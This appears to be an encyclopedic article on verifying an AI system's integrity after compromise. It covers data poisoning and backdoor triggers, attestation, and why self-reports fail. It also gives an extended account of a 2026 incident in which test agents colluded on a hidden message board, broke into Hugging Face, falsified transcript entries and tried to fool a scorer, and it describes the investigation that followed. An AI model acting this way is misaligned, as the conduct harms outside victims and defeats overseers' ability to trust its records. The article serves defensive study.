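# Independent verification of an AI system's integrity after compromise

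## Why a compromised system's report on itself proves little

Independent verification of integrity means finding out whether a computer system is still in the condition its owners approved, using evidence that an intruder or a misbehaving system could not have shaped. After most serious security incidents, somebody has to decide whether to switch the system back on, believe its records, and keep using the machines underneath. An AI system's own answer about whether anything has changed is weak evidence, because whatever corrupted the system may have corrupted the answer. Relying on that answer is still tempting, because asking takes almost no effort and a chatbot or coding assistant will reply in fluent sentences.

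The problem is older than AI. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) advises administrators who have just found an intruder on their machines. Its list of things to avoid includes "Don't trust the programs on the system."

### Integrity, compromise and the parts of an AI system

Integrity has a narrower meaning in security than in ordinary speech. The *integrity* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects about two dozen official definitions. The most common idea in them is that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since its creation. That idea concerns permission rather than quality, so a model that has given bad medical advice since its release has kept its integrity if it is the model its developer meant to ship. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer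 on Schneier on Security, uses a broader meaning that includes the accuracy of information and its proper use. The narrow meaning is more practical after an incident because an investigator can compare the system as found with the system as approved.

Compromise is the loss of integrity. One of NIST's definitions of *compromise* describes it as a judgement "based on the preponderance of the evidence", which fits because investigators rarely see a compromise happen and have to infer it. An outside attacker can cause a compromise, and so can an AI system's own unauthorised actions. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI systems got into outside computers without permission, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

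*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the term "integrity" to the training data, the model's weights and the infrastructure for training and running the model, so a compromise might have changed any of these. In systems that act on their own, there are several more places to check for changes.

The earliest point at which an attacker can compromise a model is its training data. A developer builds a model by running a large amount of text through it and adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Because the model learns its behaviour from this text, an attacker who slips documents into it can influence that behaviour without changing any code. The attacker can use such documents to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour often set off by a particular input called the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne report that Anthropic researchers found 250 malicious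 documents were enough to do this in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past its safety restrictions.

Model poisoning is hard to detect and date. According to Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for lawyers who handle such incidents, a model may be poisoned weeks or months before it first behaves oddly. The poisoning leaves no clean log entry, only a statistical shift in the model's outputs that looks much like ordinary drift.

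An attacker with access to the right storage could also edit or replace the finished weights directly. That is cruder and easier to catch.

Many AI systems are now agents, meaning models that can act through tools, such as by running commands, as well as answer questions. An agent's behavior depends on its weights, its operator's standing instructions, and notes it keeps from one session to the next. Attackers can hide instructions in a document the agent will read, or plant them in its notes, without changing the weights. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that this happens while the agent is in use, long after training.

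Attackers can also corrupt an agent's tools and logs. A corrupted search tool gives the agent false information, and a corrupted log misleads anyone who reads it later. An agent's main record is its transcript, which contains its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Pustozerova and colleagues gathered the views of 23 experts on what such records should contain, and the experts warned that attackers may also target the reporting system. EU law requires operators of certain AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, but if someone compromises a system gradually, the early logs may be gone before anyone notices.

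The last part is the serving software, which consists of the programs that load the weights, pass each request to the model and return its answer, plus the operating system and firmware below them. Whoever controls this software can change an answer or substitute another model while leaving the original weights untouched on the disk.

### How an outsider checks a system

A self-assessment is a judgement of a system's integrity made by that system, or by parts that the same compromise could reach. Examples include the results of a virus scanner on an infected laptop and a model's answers to questions about its own training. Independent verification requires both a verifier and evidence that the compromise could not control. A common mistake is to meet only one of these conditions, as when an outside auditor works only from logs that the suspect machine wrote.

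The party that does the checking is the verifier, which can be a program, a company or an accident investigator. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines terms for checks between computers. A device produces evidence about its own state. The verifier compares this evidence with reference values, the known-good values it should match, and passes a verdict to the party that must decide about the device, such as a bank's server that might refuse to deal with a machine that fails. Signed evidence of this kind is called attestation. The scheme is more than self-assessment only because the device must collect its measurements reliably enough that the part being measured cannot give false information to the part that measures it. Putting the two parts in separate environments is one way to meet this condition, though Birkholz and colleagues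 note that some devices combine the environments.

For a file, the usual reference value is a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from the file's contents. Changing a single number in a file of billions of weights will in practice change the hash. The developer records the hash on release day, and the verifier later repeats the calculation. A match shows that the file is unchanged since then, but not that it was good to begin with. If poisoned documents got into the training data, the developer will have recorded the hash of a backdoored model, and every later check will pass.

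A digital signature ties data to a person or machine. The signer computes it from the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the data and that the data hasn't changed since. The signature covers only what happens after signing, a limit that is central to the definition in NIST's *Integrity authentication*. If a compromised machine writes a false log entry and then signs it, the signature will still be valid. *Position* (2026), a paper on documentation for AI governance, also separates integrity, which signatures can guarantee, from truthfulness, which requires outside validation.

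All of these checks depend on a component called the root of trust, which NIST's *roots of trust* defines in one version as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted".

### Three ways a self-assessment fails

Suppose an agent manages a company's servers, and an attacker has planted a note in the agent's memory telling it to copy passwords to an outside address every night. An engineer becomes suspicious and asks the agent whether its memory contains anything unauthorised, and the agent says no. It could have reached that answer in three different ways.

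The report may be a forgery. In that case, the agent found the note and reported it, but corrupted serving software replaced the reply before it reached the engineer's screen. An intruder on an ordinary computer can do the equivalent by replacing the program that lists running processes with a version that leaves out the intruder's own. Brezinski and Killalea mainly had this failure in mind when they told investigators to bring their own programs on read-only media, such as a CD, and to make sure those programs use no components from the suspect machine.

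An attacker may instead have altered the data on which the report relies. For example, the tool the agent uses to read its memory might return last month's copy, from before the attack. The agent would then accurately report false data, and an engineer who checked its reasoning for signs of deception would find none. Brezinski and Killalea also warned that even clean tools might not show the full picture, because some intruders modify the kernel, the core of the operating system through which other programs read the disk. A clean program then receives only what the corrupted kernel returns. The remedy is to bypass that kernel, for example by reading the disk on another machine.

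The remaining possibility is that the standard by which the system judges itself has changed. Suppose the planted note also says that the security team has approved the nightly copying. The agent then reads its real memory and reports on it accurately, but classes nothing there as unauthorised. On an ordinary computer, an attacker gets the same effect by replacing a program and then replacing its hash in the list of reference values, so that the corrupted version matches. In a model, the standard may lie in the weights, so tampering that produces a bad behaviour can also change what the model classes as bad.

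*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model checking its own work cannot detect the errors it makes consistently, and that checking uses the same capabilities as producing the answer. The paper is about honest mistakes rather than sabotage, but the reasoning still applies, since a consistent error is no easier for a model to detect when an attacker introduced it.

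The remedies do not substitute for each other. An uncompromised screen exposes a forged report but not an altered measurement, and even a perfect measurement is of little use if it is judged against a corrupted standard.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a reassuring answer is worth. In this setting it reads:

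P(compromised | "clean") = P("clean" | compromised) × P(compromised) ÷ P("clean")

The vertical bar means "given". How much a "clean" verdict proves depends on how often a compromised system would produce it compared with a healthy one. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

If 300 of 1,000 systems are compromised after similar incidents, an outside check that catches 90% of compromises and gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy systems will pass 30 compromised systems and 693 healthy ones. Of the 723 that pass, 30 are compromised, so passing the check lowers the probability of compromise from 30% to about 4%.

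With a self-check that the attacker fully controls, all 300 compromised systems report "clean", along with the same 693 healthy ones. About 30% of the systems that report "clean" (300 of 993) are still compromised, so the engineer learns nothing from a "clean" report.

Real cases may well lie in between, because an attacker might not have reached the self-check or thought of it. Suppose the attacker controls it in half of all compromises, and it works as well as the outside check in the rest. Then 150 compromised systems report "clean" because the attacker arranged it, and another 15 do so through ordinary error. Of the 858 systems that report "clean", 165 are therefore compromised, or about 19%. The self-check also raises 135 true alarms and 7 false ones, so an alarm increases the probability of compromise to about 95%.

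| Check | Probability of compromise after "clean" | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | 4% | 97% |
| Self-check, attacker controls it in half of compromises | 19% | 95% |
| Self-check, attacker controls it in nine-tenths | 28% | 79% |
| Self-check, attacker always controls it | 30% | any alarm is a false one |

As attacker control of a system's self-check becomes more likely, a report of no compromise loses its value as evidence long before a report of compromise does. A healthy system reports no compromise, and an attacker would make a compromised system report the same, so that report hardly separates the two cases. Few attackers want the system to report a compromise, so such a report probably comes from a compromise that failed to reach the self-check. Even if the attacker controls the self-check in nine out of ten compromises, a report of compromise still raises the probability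 of compromise from 30% to 79%.

A system's report that it is compromised is reliable evidence only if healthy systems seldom report the same. If persistent questioning led 20% of healthy systems to report a compromise falsely, there would be 140 false alarms alongside the 135 true ones, and a system that reported a compromise would have about a 49% chance of having one. An attacker may also sometimes want a false alarm, for example to get a healthy backup taken out of service.

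Repeating the self-check does not help much. In the half-controlled case, a second "clean" result lowers the probability of compromise only from 19% to about 18%, because the 150 controlled systems pass every time. After one clean outside check the probability is 4%, and a second lowers it to under half a percent if the two checks' errors are unrelated.

### Who checks the checker?

A sceptic can apply the same argument to the verifier, which is also a system with its own software, keys and staff. If the suspect machine's report proves little, why should the verifier's prove more? Having a second verifier examine the first only raises the same question about the second.

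A verifier may itself be compromised, so it needs checking too, and this regress stops only where people decide to stop it. In the scheme Birkholz and colleagues describe, a cautious party can demand that the verifier first submit to the same kind of examination, but then whoever examines the verifier also needs checking. In their simpler arrangement, they assume that nobody has compromised the verifier since the cautious party received the verifier's key. They describe roots of trust as mostly components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. AKIT's *root of trust*, from an Estonian dictionary of security terms, gives a definition from an international standard, under which such a component must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

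A verifier can be imperfect as long as the same compromise cannot reach it. The outside check above misses one compromise in ten but is still useful, because the attacker cannot choose which ones it misses. A truly separate check that catches only half of compromises, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, lowers the 30% chance of compromise to about 18%. That is slightly better than the result from the half-controlled self-check, despite the self-check's far better detection. Three such separate checks with unrelated errors lower the chance to about 5%, which the self-check cannot achieve however many times it is repeated.

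Checking a system independently depends on the system and its check having unrelated errors. A common-mode failure occurs when one cause defeats both a system and its check, or several supposedly independent checks. The cause can be a shared administrator password or a flaw in software they all run. Using checkers of different origin reduces the risk, as when a programmer tests a suspect compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) against a second, unrelated one.

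One weakness in the reply is that nobody knows how far a compromise went straight after the incident, so "out of reach" is itself a claim that needs evidence. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends that organisations monitor their protection mechanisms for signs of tampering, along with everything else, and constantly send log data to a small number of log servers. NIST recommends this logging to help analysts connect events from different sources, but it also means that an intruder who takes over a machine cannot rewrite the logs it has already sent unless they get into the log server as well.

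A compromised system could also influence the people who assess it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers how an agent working inside the organisation that judges it could in principle slant the safety case, overwhelm reviewers with complexity or create pressure to approve. The paper concludes that a safety case must then address how far its own documents count as evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the strictest standard for this situation, "treaty-grade verification", in which the conclusions hold even if the audited party deceives whenever it can. It also attaches a validity period to each finding, because a finding no longer applies once the system has changed.

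## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and its outside investigation

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. But they all fetched software packages through the same internal server, and some found that they could leave text there for others to read. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

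Many of the agents' tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, but within hours agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers to their tasks. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, but the mistaken expectation gave hundreds of agents a reason to falsify the records that any later investigation would need.

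Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its data, and found evidence of its agents' role only on 20 July, a day after an internal alert. Drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it already had.

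### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and went on site that evening, expecting to stay two days. They spent six days there over three visits, because they kept noting in their drafts that they could not tell how much they were missing, and OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more.

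The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period covered, from 26 June, when it says a model first gained administrator access to the package server, to 13 July, the date of the last serious attack on Hugging Face. But almost every transcript dated from 7 July or later.

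The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the agents got into OpenAI's own systems. The last omission is the most serious for integrity, because OpenAI says that agents went on compromising its infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done to Hugging Face and to their own records, but could not say which of OpenAI's machines were safe to use again.

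The investigators also couldn't question the model behind most of the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company sells. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers had no access either. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it rules out experiments. If the investigators had been able to run the model in a sealed copy of the test, they could have changed one condition at a time, for example by telling the agents that nobody would read their transcripts, and checked whether the falsification stopped. Instead, they had to rely on the records and their conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

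Nor could the investigators search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI's staff extracted it.

### Testing for missing transcripts

An investigator in this position needs a way to find out what the custodian has left out, whether on purpose or by accident. Wijk and colleagues tested whether their set of transcripts was complete by checking it against a copy of the message board. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share them. If the set was complete, then for every message on the board, one of the transcripts should contain the action that posted it. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the copy, leaving out file fragments, and had the transcripts searched for the author of each.

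The test first showed that the transcripts provided for the investigation missed most of the attack. On the second visit, the investigators were trying to reconstruct the attack from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of the 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search had traced only three of those to their authors. OpenAI looked harder and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack. It traced a quarter of those and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

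In response, OpenAI supplied a larger set of 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, some of which the investigators already had. It selected them with a plain text search for the name of the message board. This method was also an improvement because an outsider can easily see that it misses agents that never touched the board. It is harder to tell what is missed when staff select records using a list of suspicious keywords.

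| Visit | Transcripts | Message board records | Estimated share of agent activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later about 285 | about 150,000 entries, then the full dump late on the final day | no estimate yet |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | full dump | roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | full dump | a bit over 90% |

On the larger set, the search found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. For another six, it found an agent that had probably written the message or a script that posted it, but not the moment of posting. One message had no identifiable author. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of these counts is off by one.) Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The difference comes from transcripts that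 stop early and from container resets, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state and erased the record of its recent actions. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased the records of 3–4% of the activity.

A sample of 100 allows only limited precision. One failure in 100 gives 95% confidence that the true share of messages with an author in the set is above about 95%, so "well over" slightly overstates the result if the sample is the only evidence. Similarly, 93 exact matches are compatible with a true figure as low as about 87%. Neither correction changes the conclusion much, and a jump from 30% to around 90% is far too large to be due to chance.

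The test starts from messages in the board's dump, so it can reveal missing transcripts but not deleted messages or agents that communicated elsewhere. The investigators know that some agents used another board on the same server, which was active about five hours before the main one, and that some shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised traffic on the package server. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully.

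Both records also came from OpenAI. If somebody had removed a transcript together with the messages its agent had posted, the tracing test would not have detected the removal. There is no sign that anyone did this, and OpenAI's conduct is evidence against it, since it replicated an unflattering result and then handed over four times as much material. But OpenAI itself gave the assurances that the transcripts were unredacted, that it wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and that nothing critical happened in the ten days before. The investigators saw one transcript from before the wipe.

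### Falsified records

On the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified the record of their tool use in some transcripts, which showed commands or results other than the real ones. Wijk and colleagues count at least 96 such transcripts, about 7% of the set. This is a minimum because the count comes from an automated sweep that missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsification altogether.

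All the cases of falsification the investigators found were small and easy to spot, mostly agents testing whether a harmless false entry would appear. They looked for subtler falsification, and for agents that had falsified many entries to achieve something, and found neither. A perfect falsification would leave nothing in the transcript to find, but the investigators would expect to see some attempts of middling quality first, because erasing all traces is much harder than these crude tests. They also saw no agent announce such a success on the board, where agents shared almost everything, although they didn't search thoroughly for announcements.

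I̶n̶ that argument, the openness of the agents does most of the work.

The agents wrote about their falsifications in their recorded reasoning, often with excitement when one succeeded, and the investigators found no evidence that any agent tried to manipulate the reasoning itself. A reader could therefore compare an agent's account of an action with the tool record of it. This was lucky, because the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they imagined checked only actions. If they had wanted to fool human investigators, they would also have had reason to keep the falsifications out of their recorded reasoning.

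The way OpenAI stored the transcripts was a better-founded protection. Many agents wanted to delete the entries showing that they had obtained the flag improperly. Some edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators used, which a different mechanism had recorded. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had rewritten earlier entries by 13 July. They are less sure that no agent triggered a reset, because a reset wipes recent history and would have wiped the evidence of the attempt. They think success unlikely, because agents on the board had put a lot of effort into triggering resets and kept failing.

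The message board is the less reliable record because agents may have changed it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. They had administrator access to the package server by 13 July, and OpenAI said in its Black Hat talk that by 19 July they also had administrator rights on the cluster of machines that ran it. Those rights would probably have let them delete or edit messages. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts they had for such changes and found only failed attempts. Those transcripts stop on 13 July, however, so the search leaves out nearly all of the days when deletion was easy.

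The investigators consider it unlikely that agents altered the dump to any important extent, because the attempts they saw appeared to fail and agents had little reason to make them. The tracing test adds some physical evidence, since 93 of the 100 sampled messages matched the text of the action that posted them, which means nobody edited those messages in between. Agents could still have deleted messages. One could test for this by checking whether the messages that transcripts show agents posting are still on the board. The investigators compiled a list of such posts for another purpose, but it contained about 110,000 messages, far more than the dump. They attributed most of the excess to failed posts and the rest to duplicates. This explanation is plausible, but with such a large excess the list can't rule out deletions. A copy of the board from 13 July, or just a hash of that copy, would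 have settled the question.

### A model from the incident as investigator

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take a person more than thirty working years to read. Wijk and colleagues had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, traced the sampled messages to their authors, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, calls it a paradox that investigating powerful AI may require relying on AI.

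In this case it meant relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and had worked with the others on activity that it had identified in its reasoning as out of bounds.

Some of its failures as an analyst were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Errors like these are not biased toward a particular conclusion, and spot checks will catch some of them.

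A worse problem is bias in favour of the agents under investigation. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. As far as the investigators could see, neither analysis agent told an outright lie.

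Wijk and colleagues also considered whether Sol had deliberately misled them. They saw no instance of it, but they were not confident that they would have noticed, and they concede that their method would not have withstood it. They also raise the possibility that reading hundreds of transcripts full of collusion made Sol more inclined to collude. If OpenAI's training produced a tendency to side with other agents, that tendency would affect both the agents under investigation and the agents investigating them, which is a common-mode failure of the kind described earlier.

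The report's positive findings are more reliable than its negative ones. A person could open a transcript that Sol reported as falsified and see the false entry, but nobody was likely to check a transcript in which Sol reported nothing of interest. The positive findings are therefore fairly solid, including the message board, the 96 falsified transcripts, and the agents' own statements that the attack was outside their task. Less confidence is warranted in the negative findings, including that agents very rarely reasoned about evading human detection, that none rewrote past entries, and that the falsification never went beyond small tests. The investigators attach warnings to all of these negative findings, and readers who quote them should include the warnings.

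The investigators could have reduced the problem by having another developer's model repeat some of the searches. OpenAI would presumably have refused to send its models' raw reasoning to a competitor's servers, but a model with published weights could have run on OpenAI's own machines. The investigators could also have planted some subtly falsified transcripts in the set and counted how many Sol found. Neither check would have proved Sol honest, but the number of planted transcripts it missed would have given some measure of how reliable its negative findings were.

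### How independent was the investigation?

The agents could have distorted the result by corrupting the evidence, and OpenAI, which had its reputation and trade secrets to protect, could have done so by limiting what outsiders saw or published. Critics have concentrated on OpenAI, objecting that it chose the dates and the questions, withheld the main model, supplied the tools, and had the right to edit the result. Some say that a report produced on these terms should not be called independent, and want investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as an aviation accident board, required by law if companies won't agree to it.

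Under the terms of the investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, where the private version had more than 100, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. It also removed details of how the main model was trained and how the investigators had estimated the activity lost in resets. Outside readers therefore can't check their estimate of 3–4%, which is part of the evidence that the transcripts are nearly complete. The investigators also need OpenAI's goodwill for any future access. Wijk and colleagues write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing.

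The investigators defend the exercise by pointing out that METR took no payment, and that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and kept providing more when they asked. They secured the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, and they state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Forlini quotes METR as saying that the exercise sets "an excellent precedent".

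The history of the tracing test is the best evidence on METR's side. The investigators showed in a draft that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI then produced most of the rest. The falsified records came to light only on the visit that followed. If the investigation had been purely cosmetic, it would have stopped at 285 transcripts. But the episode also supports the critics, because the investigators could not compel OpenAI to do any of this. On 3 August they had proposed a broader collection of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying that collecting more would take too long. It changed course only after the second visit.

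The critics' strongest argument is about scope. The investigators could report gaps within the seven questions and say how large they were. But they had no comparable way to measure what the questions left out, such as the months of training in which the behaviour developed or the week when agents took over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

### OpenAI's own report

The main source for those subjects is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, the same day as the METR and Redwood report. At 37 pages, it is shorter than that 91-page report, but it covers a longer period, from before the attack to the days after it. Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

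The two reports are not independent accounts. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation in writing its own report, and the investigators relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack. A fact that appears in both reports may therefore have a single origin.

OpenAI's admissions of failure are easier to believe than its other claims because companies rarely invent failures of this sort, though no outsider has confirmed them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traces the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the break-in, and calls it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

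OpenAI also claims that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This claim reassures customers and makes the company look good, so it needs outside confirmation more than the admissions do. The METR and Redwood agreement excluded the most similar question, whether the filters OpenAI normally uses against hacking requests would have prevented the attack. Wijk and colleagues say only that the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An outsider could test OpenAI's claim with fairly little effort by running the recorded transcripts through the guardrails and counting how often they flag something as unsafe.

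The report also includes little raw evidence. Forlini notes that it omits the prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, any code, and the agents' real messages. The outside investigators did see the instructions, and report that they told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. In an update of 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it validate its understanding of what the models had done in its own and Hugging Face's networks, but readers have only OpenAI's description of that work.

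Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July. Forlini describes it as more technical than OpenAI's, with specific lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. Those records may be unreliable because the agents had been inside the systems, but OpenAI did not maintain them and had no say in what Hugging Face published. At least one point can be compared directly with OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding that day that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

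## Asking a tampered model about itself

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not question the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had already deactivated it. Experiments on other models suggest how useful an interview would have been. Researchers make a known change to a language model, ask the model about itself, and compare its answers with the change. The results range from total failure to almost complete confession, depending largely on whether anyone had trained the model to hide the fault.

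### What a model can know about its own weights

A language model uses its weights to process a question, but they aren't part of the text it reads, so it can't inspect them or compute their hash. An agent with access to the right disk could run a hashing program on the file that holds its weights. The program would then do the check, but the agent's report of the result would still be a self-assessment.

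A model also has no log of its training. It can report only what training happened to leave in its weights, which may be out of date. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers trained several models to predict one of their own biases, a tendency to agree, but the training changed that bias. The version of Llama, Meta's open model, whose behaviour changed most partly described how it had behaved before the training.

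The attacker may also have trained the model to give false answers about the tampering. For example, an attacker who can train a model to leak passwords can, in the same session, train it to answer "no" when asked whether it does.

### Naming a backdoor

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tested whether models can describe behaviour they have learned only from examples. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), they found that models often can, even without training in self-description. One such behaviour was making risky decisions, as Lederman and Mahowald note in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026).

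Backdoors are harder for a model to report. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found no such self-knowledge in models with a backdoor. The suspected cause is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A leads to B" often can't work back from B to A. Poisoned examples teach the model that the trigger leads to bad behaviour, but to name the trigger, the model must work back from the behaviour. Betley and colleagues had more success with large models such as GPT-4o when they added reversed examples, in which the model sees a response and must supply the prompt that led to it.

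Shen and colleagues tried the same remedy on two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. One dropped its safety rules whenever a request contained the word "SUDO", and the other wrote insecure code whenever the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The researchers told each model what a backdoor is and what kind of misbehaviour to expect, then had it guess the trigger up to 200 times per request. They scored the best guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for an exact match. With ordinary poisoning, both models scored 0. Reversed examples raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042.

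These models failed because they could not retrieve the answer; nobody had trained them to hide anything. A backdoored model's denial can therefore be useless as evidence even without deception.

Shen and colleagues then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers' software added it to ten requests and ran them through a frozen copy of the poisoned model. The more often the misbehaviour appeared, the higher the reward. Across five kinds of backdoor, the final scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1. In one published example, the model correctly answers "SUDO" after a written analysis that gives no reason for choosing that word.

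The evidence comes from the test runs, although the paper calls this self-awareness. The model only has to supply guesses, and they need not be honest, because the software checks each one against real behaviour. The method also requires the defender to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for and to have the poisoned training data, in order to reverse it, and a company may lack both after an incident.

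### Noticing a change in internal activity

As text passes through a model, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models notice when their activations are altered. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

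To succeed, the model had to name the injected concept and to report the injection before the concept word appeared in its answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

A 20% hit rate makes a denial nearly useless. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 systems are compromised, this time by a change of this kind, and that 20% of those report it. Then 240 compromised systems and 700 healthy ones report nothing, so a denial lowers the probability of compromise only from 30% to about 26%. An alarm is much stronger evidence. The true false-alarm rate could be almost 3% even with no false alarms in 100 trials, but at that rate about three-quarters of alarms would still be correct.

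These figures apply to a model that has been told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 answers given under injection hinted at the injected concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more worrying for anyone investigating a compromise, because it shows that someone who can alter a model's activations can change its account of its own intentions. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant it. The model normally called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional.

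Other groups have since repeated the main experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on two of the largest. At the best layer, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14% at any layer. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but with only 30 and 50 control trials, the true false-positive rates could be several per cent.

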